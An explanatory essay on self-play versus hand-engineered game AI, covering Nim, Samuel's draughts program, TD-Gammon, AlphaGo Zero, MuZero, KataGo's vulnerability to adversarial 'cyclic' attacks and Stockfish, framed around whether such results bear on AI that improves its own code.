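# Self-play and hand-engineered AI: which approach extends to open environments, and what follows for an AI that improves its own code

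## What self-play is and what it is compared with

Self-play trains an AI system against or alongside itself, a past version of itself, or a copy in another role. In hand engineering, the older alternative, people write explicit rules, features or search procedures that determine how the program decides. In 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had learned the board game Go without using records of human games, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disputed what such a result implies about an AI that improves its own code. Their dispute involves two questions. The first is whether either approach extends from games to open environments, where tasks vary and run for a long time, and where there is no complete list of situations and no single fixed score. The second is whether the success of either approach gives reason to think that an AI rewriting itself could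 become generally capable, meaning that it would do well at roughly the range of tasks people do, including tasks it was not trained for. The answers depend heavily on how much people contributed to each success, which is easiest to see in a very small game.

### Four games of Nim

In a simple form of the game Nim, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can always win by starting with one, because a player who has to move with three counters left loses against correct play.

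A program can find this out by playing both sides. It keeps a *value* for each pile size, an estimate of the chance that the player about to move will win. An empty pile has value 0, since the player facing it has just lost. Every other pile starts at 0.5, which is a blank guess. On each turn the program picks the move that leaves the other side with the lowest value, and then corrects its estimate for the pile it has just left:

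new V(n) = V(n) + 0.5 × [1 − V(m) − V(n)]

Here n is the pile before the move and m is the pile after it. The formula uses 1 − V(m) because Nim is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent's chance of losing is the mover's chance of winning. The learning rate of 0.5 moves the old estimate halfway to the new one.

| Game | Counters left after each move | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | V(4) |
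|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 → 2 → 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 → 3 → 1 → 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 → 3 → 2 → 0 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 → 3 → 1 → 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |

In game 1 the first player's options are tied, and it happens to take two counters. The second player takes the other two and wins, so V(2) moves halfway from 0.5 to 1, reaching 0.75. In game 2 the first player therefore avoids leaving two counters. By game 3 every option for the side facing three counters leaves the opponent a value of 0.75, so V(3) drops to 0.375. In game 4 V(4) moves halfway to 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. The true values of V(1) to V(4) are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and all four estimates are now on the right side of 0.5.

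This is *reinforcement learning*, in which the learner tries actions and those followed by a higher score become more likely. In supervised learning, by contrast, a teacher provides the correct answer for every example. Nim gives a score only at the end of the game, and the updates carry it back, one position at a time, to the moves that led there. Since both sides choose their moves from the same table, the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

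A *policy* gives a probability for each action. If the program chooses the action with the highest value nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random, its policy at four counters after game 4 is 0.95 for taking one and 0.05 for taking two. Without the random moves, the program would never again take two from a pile of four. That does no harm here, but in a larger game the program would never retry a good move that it had mistakenly rated as bad early on.

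*Search* means looking ahead through possible actions and their consequences before choosing one. A program that looked three moves ahead in this game would find the win without learning. It would take one, the opponent would leave one or two, and it would take the rest. In bigger games, the program runs out of time to search long before it reaches the end of the game, so it has to use the values to judge the positions where the search stops.

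A table of values also fails in bigger games, because there are too many positions to list. A *neural network* can replace it. This is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, with inputs of 1 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the total is 0, which the usual conversion curve turns into 0.5. Training adjusts the weights slightly so that the output moves towards a target, in this case the value of the next position. All positions share the same weights, so what the network learns from one position also applies to similar positions that were not in its training.

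### Playing oneself, learning from rules, and changing the learner

The Nim program plays against itself. It also learns from rules alone, which means it has a simulator of the task and a score but no examples of human behaviour. Self-play and learning from rules alone are separate properties, though people often treat them as one. A program that practises escaping from a simulated maze, with a point for getting out, learns from rules alone but has no opponent. A program that studies thousands of expert games before playing against itself uses self-play but also learns from human data, meaning records of what people did or wrote.

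Under either method, people write the learning algorithm, and it stays fixed. Over four games, the Nim program changed four numbers. It did not change the update formula, the 0.5 in that formula or the choice to look one move ahead, and a million more games would not change them either. An AI that changes its own learning code would work on those parts. It might replace 0.5 with 0.1, train a new Nim player with each setting and keep the setting that produced the stronger player. Recursive self-improvement also requires that the improvements make the system, or its successor, better at making the next improvements. A stronger Nim player does not meet this requirement, because it is no better than a weak one at editing update formulas.

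The research literature blurs these distinctions. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that "self-" terms cover very different ambitions. They use "self-play" broadly enough to include a language model that invents problems and trains by solving them. Their main division is based on how improvement is judged. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or the method of improvement and has no fixed external standard. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded. Under this division, a program that edits its own code to raise its score on one unchanging test is arguably closer to the Nim learner than the phrase "rewrites itself" suggests. A checker, meaning a procedure outside the learner that decides whether an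 answer is correct, still determines what counts as better, as the rules of the game do in Nim.

### Samuel's draughts program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel described a program for the IBM 704 computer that learned draughts partly by playing itself. He estimated that exploring the game completely would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, so the program looked only a limited number of moves ahead, usually at least three and never more than twenty. It scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features. Samuel wrote a list of 38 features, and the program selected the 16 in use at any time and set their weights and signs.

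Samuel fixed one further term by hand: the advantage in pieces, with kings and ordinary men weighted three to two. This term set the program's goal. He noted that if its sign were reversed, the program would play to give its pieces away and would get better at doing so as it learned.

For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared its score for an earlier position with the score that look-ahead now returned, and adjusted its weights to reduce the difference. The Nim program does much the same but looks fewer moves ahead. Beta's weights stayed fixed during a game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's scoring. If Alpha lost several times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck. Samuel could also restore earlier settings himself.

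In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Fairly good amateurs who tried the program partway through found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. The learning was erratic, though, and Samuel rewrote parts of the procedure before a second, steadier series. After 28 games the program still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel claimed that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote its program, which is a much weaker claim than that it could play well. His 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported great improvement but a program still unable to outplay masters.

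The program was reputed to be stronger than that. According to the encyclopedia entry *Samuel's Checkers Player*, it once beat one of America's best players of the time. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which recounts the program's game against Robert Nealey, blames Samuel's work for a false impression that draughts was solved, after which researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years. A single win is weak evidence of a program's strength, so Samuel's own verdict is the better guide.

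### TD-Gammon

Samuel had wanted the program to invent its own features and reported that nobody had a satisfactory way of doing it. Some thirty years later Gerald Tesauro got part of the way with TD-Gammon, a neural network for backgammon. As Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains, the network took in a position and put out estimates for four results, a normal win or a double-stake win for either side. It chose the moves for both players, always taking the one with the best expected result. After each move its weights changed by this rule:

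w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ (k = 1 to t) λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k)

Y(t) is the network's estimate at step t, α is the learning rate, and ∇Y(k) measures how strongly each weight affected the estimate at step k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the change from Y(t) to Y(t+1) is used to correct earlier estimates. When λ is 0, the change corrects only the latest estimate, and when λ is 1, it corrects every earlier one just as strongly. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). The Nim formula is the case where λ is 0 and each position has its own weight, apart from a switch of viewpoint at each move.

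Tesauro first gave his networks only the number of pieces at each location. They began with random weights, and their early games often lasted several hundred or several thousand steps, compared with 50 to 60 in ordinary human play. The best of these networks had 40 nodes in its middle layer and trained on 200,000 games of self-play. It reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on recorded expert games using hand-made features. When he inspected the self-play networks' weights, he found patterns resembling the features a human designer might have chosen.

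Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input of the famous versions of TD-Gammon, from 1.0 onward. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.0, with more training and a two-step search, lost 7 points over 38 games. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. These are small samples for a dice game, but Tesauro also cited experts, including Robertie, who placed version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. TD-Gammon's analysis also led experts to abandon, for some opening rolls, a move that had been the near-universal choice for 30 years.

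The hand-engineered program was BKG, which Hans Berliner built in the 1970s. Robertie estimated that against world-class players BKG would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points per game and TD-Gammon 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25. Tesauro rated BKG a very strong intermediate or weak advanced player. The network that learned from the rules alone reached a strong intermediate level. This matched a program trained on human games but, by these descriptions, did not surpass BKG, the best hand-built program. TD-Gammon 1.0 surpassed BKG by combining self-play with human-designed features.

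Tesauro thought the dice helped explain why self-play had worked in backgammon. They push the learner into varied positions, ensure that even random play ends, and make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. In a game without chance, a program practising against itself can settle into a narrow set of positions and adopt a terrible strategy that looks sound only against itself. Researchers had already seen this in draughts and Go. Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder and to need an added source of randomness.

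### What people supplied

These programs can be compared by listing what people gave them under four heads.

| Program | Simulator or rules | Score | Human data | Hand-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nim learner | Rules of Nim | Win or loss | None | Value table, one-move look-ahead, update formula |
| Samuel's program, 1959 | Rules of draughts | Loss when unable to move; piece advantage as a stand-in | None in the Alpha–Beta games; book games to compare its moves with masters' | 38 features, look-ahead, learning procedure and its repairs |
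| TD-Gammon, raw input | Rules of backgammon, dice | Final result of each game | None | Network, update formula |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 and later | The same | The same | None | The same, plus expert features and a formula for doubling the stakes; search from version 2.0 |

Every learner has an entry in the last column, because somebody always writes the learning algorithm. It is useful to separate code that would work for any game, such as Tesauro's update formula, from code that holds knowledge of one game, such as his features for backgammon. A program with features like these can contain a good deal of human knowledge even if it uses no human data.

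The first column is easy to overlook because what it lists is so easy to get in board games. A computer can play backgammon far faster than people can, and can play an unlimited number of games. Tesauro pointed out that a learner may lose this advantage outside games. A program that trades on a financial market, for instance, might have only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from. He advised starting with problems where a computer can simulate most or all of the environment.

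## Go: a program that learned from the rules alone

Tesauro expected Go to be harder for self-play than backgammon, and for about two decades it was. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that two earlier self-play programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached a weak amateur level, while programs that combined search with handcrafted features reached a strong amateur level.

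DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. One of its networks learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning in self-play, and another learned to predict the winners of self-play games. AlphaGo Zero, the subject of Silver and colleagues' paper, used no expert games and started from random weights.

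### The network and the search

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs. Its input is the current board, the seven previous positions and the colour to play. The first output is a policy over 362 moves (361 points and a pass). The second is a value between −1 and 1, where 1 means the player to move is certain to win.

Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. For every move a in the tree, the program stores three numbers. P(a) is the probability that the network first gave the move. N(a) counts how often the search has tried it. Q(a) is the average value of all the positions that the search has reached through it, and starts at 0. Beginning from the current position, the search keeps taking the move with the highest score:

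score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves available in that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rated highly and the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as a move is visited more often, so in the long run Q(a) determines which move the search chooses.

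When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it. The program then includes this value in the average for every move on the path, reversing the sign at alternate moves because Go, like Nim, is a zero-sum game. This completes one simulation, and in self-play AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds. The earlier AlphaGo also played out fast games from each new position to see who won, but AlphaGo Zero evaluates positions with its network alone.

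### One position by hand

Suppose Black has only two sensible moves. Move A captures a single stone, and move B strengthens a weak group. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, but A is a mistake because White's reply kills the weak group. The numbers are invented, c is 1, and all values are from Black's point of view.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Value found | Visits to A and B | Q(A) | Q(B) |
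|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 | 1, 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | A | −0.6 | 2, 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.42 | B | +0.4 | 2, 1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.66 | B | +0.4 | 2, 2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.60 | B | +0.4 | 2, 3 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.57 | B | +0.4 | 2, 4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.55 | B | +0.4 | 2, 5 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.53 | B | +0.4 | 2, 6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

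The moves tie in the first simulation, so the search picks A, which has the higher probability. The network evaluates the position just after the capture and rates it highly. The second simulation goes one move deeper, to White's reply, where the network detects that the group is in trouble. The average for A falls to −0.2 and the search switches to B. While the search explores B, the score of A keeps rising because ΣN grows and N(A) does not. If B kept returning 0.4, the eleventh simulation would try A again.

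After eight simulations, A has two visits and B has six. The program turns these counts into search probabilities, written π, of 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The network's first guess was 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so the search has reversed the preference. In this example, the network's first guess did not reflect that A was a mistake, but its evaluation of the position one move later did, and the search passed that evaluation back to A.

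### How the search trains the network

During self-play the program stores each position together with its search probabilities π. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules and adds the result z to every stored position: 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

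The first term is the error in the value v. The second is smallest when the network's policy p matches the search probabilities. The third, with k set at 0.0001, penalises large weights to keep the network from memorising its games.

If the network gave the example position a value of 0.1 and Black won, the first term would be 0.9², or 0.81. The second term would be 0.99, and would drop to 0.56 if the policy moved from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.25 and 0.75. One position changes the weights only slightly, but after training on millions of positions, the network proposes moves that previously took a search to find.

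The next round of self-play uses the new network, which is why the program keeps improving. The network's better first guesses direct the same 1,600 simulations towards better moves, so the search looks further ahead along the most relevant lines of play and produces a better training target. The results of finished games also correct the value estimates that the search relies on. Improvement would stop if the search chose moves no better than the network's own, but AlphaGo Zero's search still chose much better ones after 40 days of training. The final network rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

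Two safeguards kept the program improving through self-play. A new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. The program also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search and, for the first 30 moves of a game, picked moves at random in proportion to how often the search had visited them. Tesauro had expected Go to need such a source of randomness in place of dice.

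### The results

AlphaGo Zero trained for three days without human intervention, playing 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours Silver and colleagues played the two programs against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on one machine with four of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

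A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Its closest rival was AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Master used the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features. It had a rating of 4,858 and lost a 100-game match to AlphaGo Zero 89 to 11. Silver and colleagues give no training time for Master, so part of this margin may come from longer training rather than the absence of human data. The match still shows that starting from human games was unnecessary.

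Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the 20-block network, the size used in the three-day run, only to imitate human moves from amateur games on the KGS Go server. The imitator was stronger at first, but the self-play program beat it within 24 hours. The self-play program played less like people even though it was stronger: on a separate set of professional games, it predicted 49.0% of the moves, compared with the imitator's 54.3%. In the paper's tables, the self-play network also had the smaller error in predicting who won those games, although a sentence in the text contradicts this. This comparison is weaker than the match with Master, because the imitator used no self-play and learned from players well below the top.

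AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including standard corner sequences, and came to prefer some variations that professionals had not known. It learned in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, chases that can run across the whole board and end in a capture, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but it did have some built-in knowledge of Go, which Silver and colleagues list. It had a perfect simulator of the rules, which it used in every search and in its practice games. It scored games by a version of the rules made for computers, because the usual human rules give no clear result until the players have settled all the boundaries. The network's layout matched the grid of the board. Because rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value, the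 program got eight training positions from each one it played. It did not have an opening book, advice on tactics or the usual ban on filling in one's own safe spaces.

People also designed the parts of the program that contain no knowledge of Go and would suit any similar game. The program did not discover these parts by playing. The network's design came from image recognition. When Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same self-play games, the newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points and combining policy and value in one network added about another 600, which together exceed the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. A separate optimisation procedure tuned the search settings.

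The simulator is the hardest of these to supply outside games, and DeepMind's MuZero removed it from the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) describes the method. One part of MuZero's network turns the position into a list of numbers. A second part takes that list and a possible move and predicts the next list, and a third gives a policy and a value for any list. The search runs through these predicted lists instead of using the game's rules to work out where a move leads. The lists are trained only to yield correct predictions of policy, value and score, so they need not depict a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor for several games, at Go and chess, and also learned a large set of Atari video games. It still needed an unlimited supply of practice games played on a real simulator, which provided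 the legal moves and the results.

KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu first published in 2019, added some knowledge of Go back. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) summarise the additions in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. One handmade input marks stones that a ladder can capture, a tactic that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn. Extra outputs predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point at the end. The program does not use these predictions to choose moves, but they speed up learning, presumably because each finished game then provides hundreds of answers to learn from instead of only a win or a loss. After the equivalent of 513 days of training on a single V100 graphics processor, KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's changes made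 training several orders of magnitude more efficient.

| Program | Simulator or rules | Score | Human data | Hand-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Rules of Go, in practice games and in search | Win or loss | Expert games | Networks, search, Go features, fast playout policy |
| AlphaGo Master | The same | The same | Expert games, to start training | AlphaGo Zero's network and search, with AlphaGo Lee's features and playouts |
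| AlphaGo Zero | The same | The same | None | Network laid out for the board, search, symmetries, training settings |
| MuZero | Rules in practice games only | Win or loss in board games, points in Atari | None | Network including a learned model, search, training settings |
| KataGo | Rules in practice games and in search | Win or loss, plus ownership of points and other extra targets | None at first; selected positions later | Similar to AlphaGo Zero, plus Go features |

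### Programs trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training another program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained much as AlphaGo Zero did, except that its opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and in its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Since a network with random weights would lose every game to a strong opponent, the adversary first played early versions of KataGo. As it started to win, it moved on to later versions and to opponents that searched more deeply.

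A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary induced KataGo to pass when the computer scoring rules gave the adversary more points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

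The researchers trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won by a different method, which did not depend on a scoring rule. The adversary builds a small living group inside KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until about a move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

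This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at this setting. When it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page on the attack team's website, records that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The page also notes that the adversary was at a disadvantage because it was predicting Wang's moves as if he were KataGo. Other amateurs also beat the adversary on a public server.

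People could also copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the attack team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server, and he still won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues estimate that a professional with that head start would beat any opponent virtually every time. PC Gamer's *A Human Has Beat an AI* reports that Pelrine thought a human opponent would easily have spotted what he was doing.

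Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. These rates are low, but both programs are stronger than any human, and a novice can beat the adversary. People have since used the attack by hand against both programs and two others, FineArt and Sai.

Wu gives his explanation in a comment under the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, and an easy way to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. This gives the right answer for a group shaped like a branching tree. In a ring, the total can travel round and include the same liberties again, so a group about to be captured appears to have plenty. Wu supports this with edited positions in which breaking the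 ring usually removes the error, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. He estimates that large rings at risk of capture occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, too rarely for training to favour a more complicated method of counting. He was over 70% confident in the general account, and nobody has yet fully traced the calculation inside the network.

Wu had seen the misjudgement before the attack. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalled testing other programs on ring-shaped groups in about 2020 or 2021 and finding the same errors. But only an opponent trained to win turned this error in odd positions into a reliable way of beating the program.

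### Attempts at defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack already under way. Within months the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring of stones.

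Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up by testing three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own, which by then included more positions and had run for longer. The second was nine rounds of training, in each of which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the updated KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. If the neighbour-to-neighbour design had caused the flaw, this change should have removed it.

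| Version under attack | Adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | The last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
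| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attacks used to build it. The version produced by the nine rounds beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of that version's compute, beat it in most games at the lower search setting, again with a ring. The gift attack used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then forbids the recapture it needs. The defences had some effect, since attacks required more compute and several worked less well as KataGo searched more. The 4% in the table is the best result for the defence. However, the networks had to learn each variation of the ring separately, while a person who understands one can handle them all.

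The flaw persisted when a vision transformer replaced the original network, which counts against part of Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same strength and habits gives the learner little reason to explore. They do not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning, and an experiment that changes the network but keeps self-play cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

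### Strength measured against oneself

Self-play never tests the program against a player with different habits. In an idealised form, it converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Practical training falls short of that, and the program's own games don't reveal the remaining weaknesses because both sides share them. Silver and colleagues knew of a milder version of this problem, in which ratings based only on the programs' games against each other would have been unrealistically high, so they included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation.

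Ratings also assume that if one player beats a second and the second beats a third, the first will beat the third. But KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary. Researchers had argued that such circles become rare among highly skilled players of real games. The cyclic attack shows that such a circle can persist at a superhuman level, although finding this one took a deliberate search with thousands of processor-days of training.

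Defenders of self-play can fairly reply that almost no ordinary opponent finds these positions. In an article in Scientific American, Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". A match in July 2026 supports the first claim. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, after months of studying the program. Son's *World No. 1 Go Player Shin Jin-seo Falls to KataGo* quotes Shin as saying beforehand that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Afterwards he was not confident that he could win consistently even with the two stones. By contrast, Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start.

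A commenter under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects that a computer did the hard part by finding the strategy, which a person merely carried out. The post's author replies that chess players also prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. The objection doesn't make KataGo safer to rely on, because once someone publishes a weakness, others can use it without repeating the search.

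Another reply is that better training would fix the problem. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more training on adversarial positions, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing to be practical. But in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so the bottleneck is producing enough attacks to train on. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods designed to find a strategy that can't be exploited, as some programs for poker and the board game Stratego do. With either approach, the program would still learn through play, but no longer against only a copy of itself.

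Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications, since Go has fixed rules and few legal moves. The comparison is imperfect because many real tasks have no opponent who can query the system at will and train against it. But Wu attributes the flaw more to how rarely certain situations arise in practice games than to a hostile opponent. If a network fails in situations that arise in fewer than one practice game in a thousand, an environment with no complete list of situations will produce such cases even if nobody searches for them.

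## Chess: hand-written engines and a self-taught program

Chess is a harder test of self-play than Go, because AlphaGo Zero had no strong hand-engineered rival. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and hand-written programs had another twenty years to improve before they played a self-taught one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how such hand-written programs work, using the example of Stockfish, an open-source engine (a program that chooses chess moves) that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Deep Blue had most of the same parts.

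### How a hand-written engine chooses a move

The older Stockfish scored a position much as Samuel's draughts program did, with a weighted sum of features. Strong players and programmers chose the features, which included material (the value of the pieces on the board), king safety, pawn structure, the pieces' freedom to move and possession of both bishops. To take an example with invented weights, suppose White is a pawn ahead (+1.0) and has both bishops (+0.3) but an exposed king (−0.8). The position then scores +0.5, or half a pawn in White's favour. Stockfish's contributors set the real weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

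The engine applies this evaluation to positions several moves ahead. In the tree below, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The numbers are the scores after Black's reply, and the engine works through them from left to right and top to bottom.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| B | −0.5 | skipped | skipped | −0.5 or lower |
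| C | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so move A is worth +0.3. Black's first reply to B lowers the score to −0.5. White already has a move worth +0.3, so B cannot be the best choice whatever the other replies score, and the engine skips them. C is worth +0.5, so the engine plays it. This method is called *alpha-beta search*, where alpha and beta are the search's two limits, the best result each side has secured so far.

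Skipping evaluations never changes the value of the best move, but the number skipped depends on the order in which the engine searches the moves. If the engine had started with C, it would have needed six evaluations instead of seven, and if it had also tried Black's best reply first each time, it would have needed five. In a tree with b moves in every position and an even depth of d moves, the best order reduces the number of evaluations from b^d to 2b^(d/2) − 1. With 30 moves per position and a depth of eight, that is a reduction from 656 billion to about 1.6 million. Engines therefore put a lot of effort into guessing which moves are good before searching them, for example by running a shallower search first.

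Much of the remaining code is chess knowledge about which moves to search and how far. A weighted sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange, so the engine follows captures until the position is quiet before evaluating it. It looks further ahead after a check and less far after moves that seem unpromising. It also abandons some lines using riskier rules than alpha-beta. One rule assumes that passing would be worse than moving, which is true in most positions but not in some endings. Precomputed tables give perfect play once six or fewer pieces remain, and sometimes seven. In *AlphaZero* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues count thousands of handcrafted rules in engines of this kind.

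### Thousands of games for each change

Nobody can tell by reading the code whether a new rule makes Stockfish stronger. Contributors therefore use Fishtest, a system in which volunteers' computers play the changed program against the old one. A test of August 2020 shows the arithmetic. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the changed version won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Counting a draw as half a point, its share s of the points was 0.63, which converts to an Elo lead by this formula:

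lead = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

The result is 93 points, with a margin of error of about two points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so it would have been about 21 points in a 600-game match. This change was exceptionally large. Recent releases, which each combine many changes, have gained at most 27 to 46 points, so a 600-game match would usually miss the effect of a single ordinary change.

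Stockfish gained about 80 Elo points a year over the five years to 2021, according to the release notes for Stockfish 14. It improves through a slow loop in which people propose changes and keep or reject them based on games against the previous version. Like the Nim learner, a stronger Stockfish is no better at proposing the next change, so the loop is not recursive self-improvement.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

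Researchers had put learned evaluations into chess engines before AlphaZero, but none of those engines had displaced the best hand-written ones. Silver and colleagues list several, including Meep, which learned the weights for handcrafted features through self-play and won 13 of 15 games against international masters. AlphaZero dropped both the hand-written evaluation and alpha-beta search. It used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm, adapted to allow for draws and for games without Go's symmetries.

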